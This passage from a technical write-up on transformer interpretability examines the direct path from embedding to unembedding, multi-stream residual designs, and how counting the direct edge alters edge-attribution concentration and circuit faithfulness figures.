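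When $f$ is perpendicular to $h$, the middle term is zero, so 25 perpendicular outputs of length 1 add up to a vector of length 5. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses this argument to explain why later layers write larger outputs. After $L$ contributions of length 1, a layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite the stream. Only outputs that point against the stream can shrink it, and outputs that point along it make it grow faster. According to *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), this faster growth can happen early in training, when layers write vectors in roughly the same direction as the original embedding.

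If each output is a fixed fraction of the current stream, the stream's length grows exponentially. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports exponential growth, with the average length rising from 9.26 to 941.86 in Llama-3.2-1B. It gives the second figure for layer 31, but that model has only 16 layers, so the numbers may come from a different model. If the numbers are roughly right for some model, that model's embedding is about 1% as long as the final stream, as in the example above.

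The ratio also depends on the scale of the initial weights. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the size of the embedding with the size of everything the blocks add to it, $x_{\text{final}} - x_0$. It analyzes a network with small initial weights and finds one scale at which the two are about equally large. At other scales, one outgrows the other as the model gets wider.

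Growth in the residual stream's norm alone does not reduce the embedding's share of a logit difference, since the same $\rho$ applies to all components. The share falls only if the blocks also write along the readout direction.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured growth and erasure in Llama 3.1 (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8, 14 and 32 billion). They mostly used ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. They divided the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream it was added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The ratio was steadier in the Qwen models, and Qwen 3 32B was the only model whose early layers mattered less than its late ones.

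Csordás and colleagues then took the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream. A negative value suggests that the layer is erasing existing content, a positive value that it is strengthening that content, and zero that it is adding something new. In Llama 3.1 70B, the first layer was near zero and the next few were mostly positive. The rest of the first half tended to erase. The sign flipped around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened existing content. The other models showed a similar pattern. Csordás and colleagues note that the method is limited because features may overlap in the stream, and because a layer that erases one thing while writing another will show only the erasure.

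These results make it plausible that the first half of the network erases much of the embedding, but they don't test this, because the cosine compares each output with the whole residual stream. After a few layers, most of the stream may consist of block outputs, so a negative value could mean that a layer is removing earlier block outputs and leaving the embedding intact. Similarly, the later layers could be strengthening those outputs rather than the embedding.

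A more specific measure would follow the embedding's own direction:

$$c = \frac{x_0\cdot x_{\text{final}}}{\lVert x_0\rVert^2} = 1 + \sum_{\text{blocks}} \frac{x_0\cdot f}{\lVert x_0\rVert^2}$$

The value is 1 if the blocks made no net change along the embedding's direction, 0 if they cancelled the embedding, and above 1 if they reinforced it. A running total over the blocks shows where the change happens. Since embeddings may share a component that blocks write to for unrelated reasons, one should compute the same sum for other tokens' embeddings as a control.

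Csordás and colleagues also replaced the entire residual stream at one position and layer with an average. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the stream at the tokens of an arithmetic problem changed the answer's probabilities when done in the first half of the network, but had minimal effect later. This is evidence of when later positions stop using information from those tokens. It does not isolate the direct path, because that path involves only the token at the position of the prediction, and the replacement also removes everything the blocks have written there.

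Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied similar tests to 26 protein sequence models. Skipping late layers usually had little effect on later computation, but in ESM3 the layers with the weakest effects were mostly the earliest ones. These tests skip whole layers and always leave the embedding in the sum.

### Why studies of path length don't settle the matter

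Other research suggests that networks with skip connections rely on short paths, and the direct path is the shortest. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) studies image classifiers. A signal can pass through each module or skip it, so a network with 54 modules has $2^{54}$ paths, or about 18 quadrillion. Most of these paths go through about half the modules.

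Training adjusts a network's weights using a signal called the gradient. Veit and colleagues sampled paths of each length and measured the gradient that reached the input through them. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. When they multiplied the average gradient at each length by the number of paths of that length, almost all of the total came from paths through 5–17 modules, which make up 0.45% of all paths. A network trained with only 23 random modules active at a time, so that its paths had about these lengths, had an error rate of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the normal network.

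That experiment kept the skip connections on throughout, so it never removed the path that skips every module. Counting paths doesn't show how much this path matters either, because it is only one among quadrillions, even if it carries a large part of the answer.

Gradients have a different problem. In a transformer with the normalisation scale held fixed, the gradient that reaches the embedding through the direct path is

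$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_j (q_j - y_j)\,(\gamma\odot u_j)$$

where $q_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. This depends on how wrong the prediction was, not on whether the embedding made it better or worse. A direct path that contributes nothing to the answer can still carry a strong gradient.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, did the same kind of path analysis for attention. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, the number of paths through exactly $l$ heads is

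$$\binom{L}{l}H^l$$

A transformer with six layers of two heads has 1 path that passes through no heads, 12 that pass through one and 240 that pass through four. Dong and colleagues proved that without skip connections and MLP blocks, the vectors at all positions rapidly become identical as layers are added. The direct path can prevent this because it carries each token's embedding through unchanged. This explains why a transformer needs skip connections, but not how much a trained one uses the direct path for its answers.

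They also ran paths of different lengths on their own in small trained models, which is closer to a real test. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.8 on memorising random labels, 0.6 on sorting letters and 0.65 on finding which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. Long paths did little better than guessing, and the direct path held no useful information about any of the tasks. They suggest that the direct path failed because it can't use information from other positions. That can't fully explain the sorting result, because the letter A is likely to come first whatever the other letters are, so the direct path could have beaten chance without that information. Running a path alone also doesn't show what it adds when the other paths are present.

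### Several streams in place of one

The parallel residual streams of DeepSeek-V4 come from a design called hyper-connections. With the $n$ streams as rows of a matrix $X_l$, each attention or MLP block $F_l$ updates them by

$$X_{l+1} = H^{\text{res}}_l X_l + \big(H^{\text{post}}_l\big)^{\top} F_l\big(H^{\text{pre}}_l X_l\big)$$

$H^{\text{pre}}_l$ combines the streams into one input for the block, $H^{\text{post}}_l$ distributes the block's output among them, and $H^{\text{res}}_l$ mixes the streams. In the manifold-constrained version (mHC) that DeepSeek-V4 uses, the entries of $H^{\text{res}}_l$ are never negative, and each row and column sums to 1.

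When a transformer has several residual streams, the direct path splits into many routes, because the embedding can move between streams at every block without passing through the block itself. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This model has 43 layers, two blocks per layer and four streams, so there are $4^{86}$ routes from the embedding to each final stream.

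Fortunately, they add up to something simple. Zhao and colleagues found that the four streams start out identical, so each is a copy of the embedding. Mixing identical copies with weights that add up to 1 gives the same vector again:

$$H^{\text{res}}_l \begin{pmatrix} x_0\\ \vdots\\ x_0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} x_0\\ \vdots\\ x_0\end{pmatrix}$$

The embedding therefore reaches the end of every stream with a coefficient of one, as in an ordinary transformer. This is only as exact as the iterative procedure the model uses to enforce the constraint. Tracing a block's output to the end requires computing the product of all later mixing matrices, but tracing the embedding doesn't, because each row of its product sums to one. Subtracting $x_0$ from every stream just before the model combines them cuts the direct path. The original hyper-connections lack the constraint, so the embedding's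 coefficient in each stream must be computed as the corresponding row sum of the full product.

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices with the identity, so that streams no longer exchanged anything. Doing this in layers 22–42 raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by only 1.9%, but doing it in layers 0–21 raised it by 41%. The identity's rows also add up to 1, so neither replacement affects the embedding's own term. The increases in perplexity must come from changes to what the blocks read and write.

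*Ablate and Rescue* sets two of the four streams in a 781-million-parameter model to zero at some layer, restores one of them, and measures how much of the damage to the output distribution this repairs. On average, restoring one stream repaired 58–84% of the damage. Streams 0 and 2 could largely stand in for each other. Streams 1 and 3 had similar contents but were not interchangeable, since restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage and restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%. If this model's streams also start as copies of the embedding, any surviving stream still carries a copy, which may account for some of the recovery. The experiment can't separate the embedding's contribution from that of the blocks.

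Models seem to vary in how they divide work between streams. Zhao and colleagues found that a typical block in DeepSeek-V4-Flash effectively used about two of the four streams, and that the dominant stream changed with depth. They cite earlier work on much smaller models in which a single stream dominated throughout. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found little sign of a dominant stream in models fine-tuned with the method. These differences don't change the embedding's coefficient under the constraint, but they do affect how much else each stream contains.

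### Learned weights on the embedding

Other recent designs do change the coefficient. Kimi Team (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, argue that adding every layer's output with a fixed weight of one makes the stream grow and dilutes each layer's contribution. Their design gives every layer its own weighted mix of the embedding and earlier outputs instead. *Depth Memory* (2026) writes the input to layer $l$ as

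$$a_l = \alpha_{l,0}\,x_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,f_i$$

where $f_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and the weights are positive and add up to 1. The model computes them anew for each token. Any layer can thus take in the embedding strongly, however late it comes, or nearly ignore it. If the unembedding receives its input through the same kind of mix, the direct path has a coefficient between 0 and 1 that varies from token to token, and a direct score has to include it.

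A block version saves memory by adding up the outputs of several consecutive layers and giving each group one weight. The embedding keeps its own weight so that the input is always reachable, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters that uses this version. Zhao and colleagues mention two other variants. Hy4-preview has four streams with identity mixing, which leaves the embedding's coefficient at one. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses gates that depend on the input, so the embedding's coefficient there would have to be measured.

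Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, tested whether the visible weights show how important the embedding is, using a model with 600 million parameters trained with the block version. In each of 200 prompts, the model had to recall the value that went with a given key and choose it from four candidates. Javadov removed one source at a time from the mixes and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1.

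| Source removed from the inputs of MLP blocks | Average weight | Drop in log-probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Current group of layers | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| Previous group | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older groups | 0.083 | −0.19 |

The embedding had less than half the weight of the current group but five times the effect. Nearly all of that effect came from MLP blocks in the first third of the network. In the last third, removing the embedding from the inputs of either attention or MLP blocks changed the log-probability by 0.002 or less. Late blocks in this model evidently made almost no use of the embedding on this task, even though they had direct access to it. However, these results cover only the inputs to attention and MLP blocks, and Javadov did not remove the embedding from the input to the unembedding.

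## How counting the direct edge changes a concentration figure

After scoring every edge, researchers still have to decide whether to include the direct edge in the total. A concentration figure is a ratio, so including or excluding one large edge can change it a lot, even though every other score stays the same.

### How edges get their scores

The plain way to score an edge is to ablate it and record the change in the task score. In GPT-2 small this takes 32,491 ablations. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of them at once from gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, write the score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

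$$s_{u\to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the normal prompt and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, which resembles the normal one but has a different correct answer. $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges. The *edge attribution patching* (EAP) documentation page for the open-source library AutoCircuit describes the same quantity as a derivative with respect to a mask. Each edge has a mask value that blends the normal signal into the replacement, and EAP measures how fast the output changes as that value moves away from zero.

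For the direct edge, this estimate is very accurate if the metric is a logit difference, because the final normalisation is the only nonlinear step between the edge and the logits. It can be poor if the metric is a probability or a loss. When the model is confident, small changes barely affect its probabilities, so the gradient and the estimate are close to zero even if removing the edge completely would hurt performance.

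EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $x$ and $x'$:

$$s_{u\to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Hanna and colleagues use five steps. Averaging also allows the divergence from the model's own predictions to be used as the loss. Plain EAP can't use this loss because the divergence and its gradient are both zero on the normal prompt.

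A concentration figure depends on the scoring method as well as the model, because different methods can score the same components very differently. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal that conserves credit from layer to layer. The two methods' scores for the same components on the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

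### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure is $C_k$, the share of the total held by the top $k$ edges, but it requires choosing $k$.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, needs no such choice. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) uses it to tell attention heads with a few sharp peaks from heads that spread their attention widely. The same formula works for edges. With the magnitudes of $n$ scores sorted from smallest to largest,

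$$G = \frac{2\sum_{u=1}^{n} u\,|s_u|}{n\sum_{u=1}^{n}|s_u|} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

This is 0 if all edges have equal scores and close to 1 if one edge of many holds everything.

Both measures use only the scores. The third common measure, the size of the smallest circuit that reaches a set level of faithfulness, requires testing actual circuits. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein models, added edges in order of their EAP-IG scores and found that 5.2% of the edges were enough in ESM-3 and 3.3% in ESM-C. The models had to fill in a masked position, where the input token is the mask itself. If the comparison prompt masks the same position, the direct edge carries the same vector in both prompts and scores zero, so the percentages describe only the rest of the graph.

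*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes two related measures that do not require choosing a level of faithfulness. Both are based on the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. A direct edge with a large positive score makes the curve rise at the first step, which raises CPR.

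### A ten-edge example

Suppose a graph has ten edges, ignoring input edges. The direct edge scores 6, one output edge scores 2, and eight intermediate edges score 0.25 each. A researcher could count the direct edge at its full score or leave it out of the graph. The direct edge could also be in the graph with a score of zero, which happens when patching uses two prompts that end in the same token.

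| | Counted at 6 | Left out | Counted, but scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Total score | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Share of the top edge | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the top two edges | 80% | 56% | 56% |
| Share of the intermediate edges | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Edges needed for 85% of the total | 4 | 7 | 7 |

The eight intermediate edges have the same scores in every column, but their reported share of the importance could be a fifth or a half, depending on the column.

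The last two columns differ only because the Gini coefficient counts an edge even when its score is zero. In a graph of realistic size, one extra zero doesn't visibly change the coefficient. The distinction still matters because a paper in the last column can truthfully state that its graph includes the direct edge.

Converting between the first two columns requires only the direct edge's share of the total, $p$. With a prime for figures that leave the direct edge out, and provided that it is among the top $k$,

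$$C_k = p + (1-p)\,C'_{k-1}$$

If the direct edge is the largest of all,

$$G = p - \frac{1}{n} + (1-p)\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,G'$$

In the example, $p$ is 0.6, and the second formula gives $0.6 - 0.1 + 0.4\times 0.9\times 0.389 = 0.64$.

These formulas also show that, in a large graph, adding the direct edge can change the top edges' share much more than the Gini coefficient. Suppose that GPT-2 small's other 32,490 edges have a Gini coefficient of 0.95 and that the top nine account for 15% of their total. Adding a direct edge with $p = 0.2$ raises the Gini coefficient only to 0.96, but it raises the share of the top ten edges to 32%, about twice what it would be without the direct edge. A nearly unchanged Gini coefficient is therefore not evidence that the direct edge leaves the top edges' share unchanged.

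Kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are, can move in the opposite direction from the Gini coefficient. In the example, kurtosis is 6.8 with the direct edge counted, 7.1 without it and 7.8 with it set to zero, so the version with the highest Gini coefficient has the lowest kurtosis. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, use kurtosis and entropy to argue that reinforcement learning makes edge scores less concentrated. Their graph has an edge from the embedding to every later state, including the last, so the direct edge is counted. Because they replace signals with zero, matching last tokens don't cancel its score. A change in that score alone could change their kurtosis and entropy values.

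Grouping edges by endpoint type doesn't isolate the direct edge either. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) takes the top 400 edges and divides each endpoint type's share of those edges by its share of the model's components. The direct edge connects the embedding to the logits, so it can raise the ratio for both types.

The concentration figure also depends on whether signed scores or their magnitudes are averaged over prompts. On a task like IOI, the direct edge's contributions cancel across prompts, so averaging signed scores makes the edge disappear from the figure.

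### Faithfulness and the empty circuit

Faithfulness has a similar problem with its baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a common definition that subtracts the score of the empty circuit, in which the researchers have ablated everything in the graph:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness is $(m(C) - m(\varnothing))/(m(M) - m(\varnothing))$, where $m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ the circuit's and $m(\varnothing)$ the empty circuit's. Suppose the full model scores 4.0 and the circuit 3.7. If the empty circuit scores 0, the faithfulness is $3.7/4.0 = 0.925$. Now suppose the code never ablates the direct path, and this path alone gives the empty circuit a score of 2.5. The faithfulness is then $(3.7 - 2.5)/(4.0 - 2.5) = 0.80$.

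The circuit scores 0.3 below the full model in both cases. That gap is 7.5% of the full score but 20% of what the blocks add to the direct path. Hanna and colleagues aim for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance. The circuit meets that standard if performance means the full score, of which it recovers 92.5%, but not if it means only what the blocks add, of which it recovers 80%.

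Both figures are legitimate. The first measures how much of the model's score a circuit explains, provided that the circuit's edge list includes the direct edge. The second measures how much of the blocks' work the circuit explains. A figure can overstate what the circuit explains if the direct path is always on and its score isn't subtracted. *The Validation Gap* (2025), a study of arithmetic in language models, defines faithfulness as a ratio of logit differences without subtracting a baseline. By that definition, if an always-on direct path contributes 2.5, a circuit with no edges would have a faithfulness of 62.5%.

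The size of the smallest circuit that reaches 85% also changes. In the ten-edge example, if effects add up and the direct path is always on, the circuit needs three of the nine remaining edges under a plain ratio and seven when the baseline is subtracted.

In Hanna and colleagues' patching procedure, a run that keeps no edges is identical to a run on the corrupted prompt, so the baseline $m(\varnothing)$ is the corrupted prompt's score. If the clean and corrupted prompts end in the same token, that score already includes the direct path's contribution, and subtracting the baseline removes that contribution. The result then measures the blocks' contribution, whether or not the graph formally includes the direct edge.

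The choice of corrupted prompt also affects the figure, independently of the direct path. Hanna and colleagues' corrupted IOI prompts make the two names about equally likely, which puts the baseline near 0, while the corrupted prompts in their subject-verb agreement task reverse the right answer. If the baseline were −4.0 instead of 0, the circuit that scores 3.7 would have a faithfulness of $7.7/8.0 = 0.96$.

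The corrupted run can use the same prompt as the clean run. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) studies refusal by running the same harmful prompt with one direction removed from the model's internal vectors. The direct edge can then differ between the two runs by at most the part of the embedding along that direction. The paper calls the result a "reconstruction circuit" because it depends on the chosen endpoints and may not show how refusal normally arises from the input.

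Some studies deliberately include the embedding in their circuits. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which examines sentences that mislead the reader at first, includes the embedding and the first layer's features in its Pythia circuits without counting them toward circuit size. This inflates the concentration figure if these components help the right answer and the empty circuit lacks them, but it is harmless if the empty circuit includes them too.

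Faithfulness can also exceed 100%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports such values without capping them, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found a median well over 100% for the published IOI circuit when ablating individual edges at specific positions. One possible cause is a direct path that favours the wrong answer. If the direct path lowers the score by 1.0 and the blocks raise it by 5.0, the full model scores 4.0, and a circuit with everything except the direct edge scores 5.0, or 125%.

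Researchers disagree about how to treat negative edges. Selecting edges by magnitude adds a harmful direct edge to the circuit early, which lowers faithfulness at small circuit sizes and raises CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding negative edges.

Faithfulness also depends on whether scores are averaged before or after dividing, especially when the direct path helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Suppose the blocks add 0.8 to the right answer's score on each of two prompts, while the direct path adds 0.4 on one and subtracts 0.4 on the other. The full model scores 1.2 and 0.4, and a circuit without the direct edge scores 0.8 on both. Dividing the circuit's average score by the full model's gives a faithfulness of 100%, but averaging the two prompts' ratios, as *The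 Validation Gap* does, gives 133%.

### Finding out which convention a study uses

Papers rarely state how they treat the direct edge. Several checks can settle it:

1. **Reproduce the edge count.** Hanna and colleagues' total of 32,491 for GPT-2 small, for instance, includes the direct edge. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 1,324 edges for Pythia-70M, with a single input per head. That model has 54 heads and MLP blocks, and 1,269 edges end at one of them. The remaining 55 must be 54 output edges and the direct edge.
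2. **Look for the edge by name.** AutoCircuit, the library that Bayat Makou and colleagues used, calls the two ends of its graph "Resid Start" and "Resid End", so the direct edge runs from the one to the other.
3. **Run the empty circuit.** Take two prompts with different last tokens, patch every edge in the graph, and compare the logits with those of an ordinary run on the corrupted prompt. If they match, the code ablates the direct path. If they differ by what you would get from putting the original embedding back into the final sum, the direct path is always on.
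4. **Check for edges that the code removes later.** Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, note that the code of InterpBench, a set of small models with known circuits, drops some edges before evaluation. The edge count of the original graph would not reveal this.

*how to do patching fast*, a post that introduces AutoCircuit, mentions that the original ACDC code counts "Direct Computation" edges and AutoCircuit does not. These edges are bookkeeping links inside a component, such as the one from a head's query input to its query. Despite their name, they are unrelated to the direct path from embedding to unembedding.

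Circuits made of nodes need a separate check. Patching a node is the same as patching all of its outgoing edges, so the 2025 shared task counts a node as all of those edges. In GPT-2 small, including the embedding as a node therefore adds 445 edges to the circuit's size, including the direct edge.

Cleaning up a circuit can also favour the direct edge. After selecting edges, Hanna and colleagues delete every node left with no incoming or no outgoing edges. If the top two edges are the direct edge and an edge from a block to the output, the second is deleted because its block has no incoming edge. This step never removes the direct edge, which connects the input to the output by itself.

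### Does a strong direct path hide the intermediate edges?

If counting the direct edge can cut the intermediate edges' share from 50% to 20%, a finding that they hold little importance may be an artefact. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. The direct edge has a large score on the task.
2. The total that serves as the denominator includes this score.
3. The intermediate edges' share is therefore smaller than it would be without the direct edge.
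4. Readers take a small share to mean that an edge matters little.
5. Intermediate edges therefore look less important than they are.

The direct edge's score varies by task and has to be measured. In a study whose prompts all end in the same token, patching gives the direct edge a score of zero, so counting it can't explain a low share for the intermediate edges. Whether the total includes the direct edge depends on the code. If it does, every other edge's share is multiplied by $1-p$, where $p$ is the direct edge's share of the total.

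Counting the direct edge changes an intermediate edge's share of the total but not its effect. In the ten-edge example, cutting an intermediate edge lowers the score by 0.25 whether or not the total includes the direct edge. Reporting the scores themselves avoids the mistake of reading a small share as a small effect.

There is also a stronger version of the argument, in which the direct path lowers the intermediate edges' scores and not only their shares. Whether it can do so depends on how effects combine. Tan and colleagues define the interaction of two edges, $e$ and $f$, as the effect of patching both minus the effects of patching each alone:

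$$I(e,f) = D(e,f) - D(e) - D(f)$$

$D$ is the change in the task metric from patching the edges in brackets. Equivalently, $I$ is the effect of cutting $e$ with $f$ already cut, minus the effect of cutting $e$ with $f$ intact.

If effects are additive, $I$ is zero, and the stronger version fails. The direct path changes neither the scores of the intermediate edges nor their ranking. It can still change which of them are included in a circuit if the selection rule depends on the total. For example, a rule that keeps every edge with at least 3% of the total would drop all eight intermediate edges if the total includes the direct edge (2.5% each) and keep them all if it doesn't (6.25% each).

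Softmax saturation breaks this additivity. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the direct path adds 3 to the log-odds of the right one and an intermediate edge adds 1.

| Signals present | Log-odds | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.982 |
| Direct path only | 3 | 0.953 |
| Intermediate edge only | 1 | 0.731 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 |

Cutting the intermediate edge lowers the probability by 0.029 with the direct path present and by 0.231 without it. The interaction is −0.202, and the strong direct path reduces the edge's measured effect by a factor of almost eight. In log-odds, cutting the edge lowers the score by 1 in either case, so the interaction is zero.

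The scoring method then determines how this interaction enters the concentration figure:

| Method | Direct edge | Intermediate edge | Direct edge's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating one edge at a time | 0.251 | 0.029 | 90% |
| EAP | 0.053 | 0.018 | 75% |
| EAP-IG, many steps | 0.362 | 0.121 | 75% |

The last row assumes that the blends shrink both signals to zero at the same rate. The EAP scores are far too small because the gradient is nearly zero at a probability of 0.982. The EAP-IG scores add up to 0.482, the full drop in probability from cutting both edges. Tan and colleagues point out that EAP leaves out the interaction, while EAP-IG distributes it among the single edges without showing which pairs it came from.

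Saturation can also change the ranking of intermediate edges when the direct path is strong on some prompts and weak on others. Suppose edge A adds 1.0 to the log-odds on prompts where the direct path already gives 3, and edge B adds 0.5 on an equal number of prompts where nothing else favours either answer. A's effect on the log-odds is twice B's. But cutting A lowers the probability by 0.029 on its prompts, while cutting B lowers it by 0.122, so B ranks higher when the effect is measured in probability.

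Tan and colleagues also derive an approximation for two edges that enter the same component. If the edges' signals change by $\Delta m_e$ and $\Delta m_f$, then

$$I(e,f) \approx \Delta m_e^\top\, Q\, \Delta m_f$$

where $Q$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that component's input. For the direct edge and an output edge, the component is the unembedding. With a logit difference and a fixed normalisation scale, the metric is linear in the final residual stream, so $Q$ is zero and there is no interaction. The approximation holds only for small changes. For the two signals in the saturation example it gives −0.051, a quarter of the true interaction.

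Normalisation produces an interaction even for logit differences. Suppose that the scores in the ten-edge example are dot products divided by a scale of 1, and that removing the embedding lowers the scale to 0.8. The other edges then contribute $4/0.8 = 5$ instead of 4, and each intermediate edge contributes 0.31 instead of 0.25. The direct path had therefore reduced their contributions by a fifth. The scale divides all of them by the same number, so their ranking stays the same as long as no single intermediate edge changes the scale much. Tan and colleagues tested models without normalisation layers, so this effect can't occur in them.

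Backup components also make intermediate edges look weak, independently of the direct path. Suppose two edges carry the same signal, which improves performance by 2, and either edge is enough. Cutting one changes nothing, so both score zero, but cutting both lowers performance by 2, and the interaction is −2. The direct edge has no such backup because no block comes after it. Scoring edges one at a time therefore understates redundant edges but not the direct edge, which biases the comparison in the direct edge's favour.

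Edges in series have the opposite problem. If the output edge in the ten-edge example gets its entire signal from the eight intermediate edges, cutting it lowers the task score by 2, and also cutting an intermediate edge lowers it no further. Each pair of the output edge and an intermediate edge therefore has an interaction of +0.25. The edge scores sum to 10, but the task score is 8, because the sum counts the same signal twice. The intermediate edges hold 20% of the summed scores, but cutting them all would remove 25% of the task score, which is everything the blocks contribute.

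**The granularity of the graph** matters for the same reason. A model can send a signal from an early head to a late one over one long skip edge, or several blocks in between can read it and pass it on. Let the signal be worth 2 and replace the eight intermediate edges in the example:

| How the signal travels | Intermediate share, direct edge counted | Intermediate share, direct edge left out |
|---|---|---|
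| One skip edge, score 2 | 20% | 50% |
| Four edges in a chain, score 2 each | 50% | 80% |

Each link in the chain scores 2 because cutting any one of them removes the whole signal. Task performance is the same in both rows.

Drawing a finer graph of the same model also changes the figures. Splitting each of the eight original intermediate edges into ten equal parts leaves their combined share at 20% but raises the Gini coefficient from 0.64 to 0.78. The direct edge can't be split this way in the usual graphs. It remains one edge whether attention blocks have one input or dozens, so it tends to stand out more as the rest of the graph gets finer.

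Relations between edges may hold information that single-edge methods miss, though the evidence is modest. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a known circuit. On 16 unseen cases, its median area under the ROC curve was 0.946 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.926 for a version that couldn't pass information between edges. They caution that interactions may not be the reason for the gain.

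The argument is therefore valid as a warning about shares. As a claim about the model, it holds for probabilities and other metrics that saturate, and it holds weakly because of the normalisation, but it is false for logit differences at a fixed scale.

### What to report

A reader can undo most of these choices if the study gives enough detail:

- **The scores with and without the direct edge.** Giving the direct edge's own score and the total is enough to convert every share. For the ten-edge example, a sentence would do: "The intermediate edges hold 20% of the total, or 50% without the direct edge, which scores 6 of 10."
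- **The empty circuit's score**, in the same units as the full model's, and whether the direct path was on when it was measured. Raw scores for the circuit and the full model let others compute faithfulness with the baseline they need.
- **The replacement value.** It changes the ranking as well as the size of scores. When Li and Janson scored GPT-2 small's heads and MLP blocks on IOI, the rank correlation with patching from matched prompts was 0.590 for zero ablation and 0.825 for mean ablation.
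- **The prompt pairs**, including whether they end in the same token. If they do, the direct edge needs a second measurement with zero or an average embedding from ordinary text, and that score should stand apart from the patching scores, because the two kinds don't belong in one total.

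## What edge-level studies find about direct, skip and intermediate edges

Three circuit studies from 2026 describe their graphs and prompts in enough detail to apply these checks. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for circuits that copy a word from earlier in the text. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for circuits that choose between animate and inanimate nouns. Senthil Kumar retrained models to make their circuits smaller. All three studies include the direct edge in their graphs and replace the signal on a removed edge with its value on a corrupted prompt. The direct edge can therefore have a nonzero score only if the original and corrupted prompts end in different tokens.

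| Study | Models | Task | Selection of edges | Can the direct edge score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues | five Pythia models | copying a random word | ACDC | yes |
| Punzo and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | animate or inanimate noun | EAP-IG | no |
| Senthil Kumar | eight models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen3-4B | IOI, repeated word pairs, Python docstrings | EAP-IG with retraining | no |
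| Senthil Kumar | the same eight | subject–verb agreement | EAP-IG with retraining | yes, if the prompt ends in the noun before the verb |

(The entry for docstrings assumes the usual form of that task, in which every prompt ends in ":param".)

### Copying circuits and the base rate for skip edges

Bayat Makou and colleagues used copying prompts that contain five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model has to predict the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five, so the last token changes. For each model, they ran ACDC three times on each of five word sets, four drawn from different word-frequency bands and one mixed control, producing 75 circuits across all models.

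Most of the edges in these circuits are skip edges, but so are most of the edges in the graph. A model with $L$ layers has $L(L-1)/2$ pairs of distinct layers, and $L-1$ of those pairs are adjacent. The share of pairs with at least one layer in between is

$$1-\frac{L-1}{L(L-1)/2} = 1-\frac{2}{L}$$

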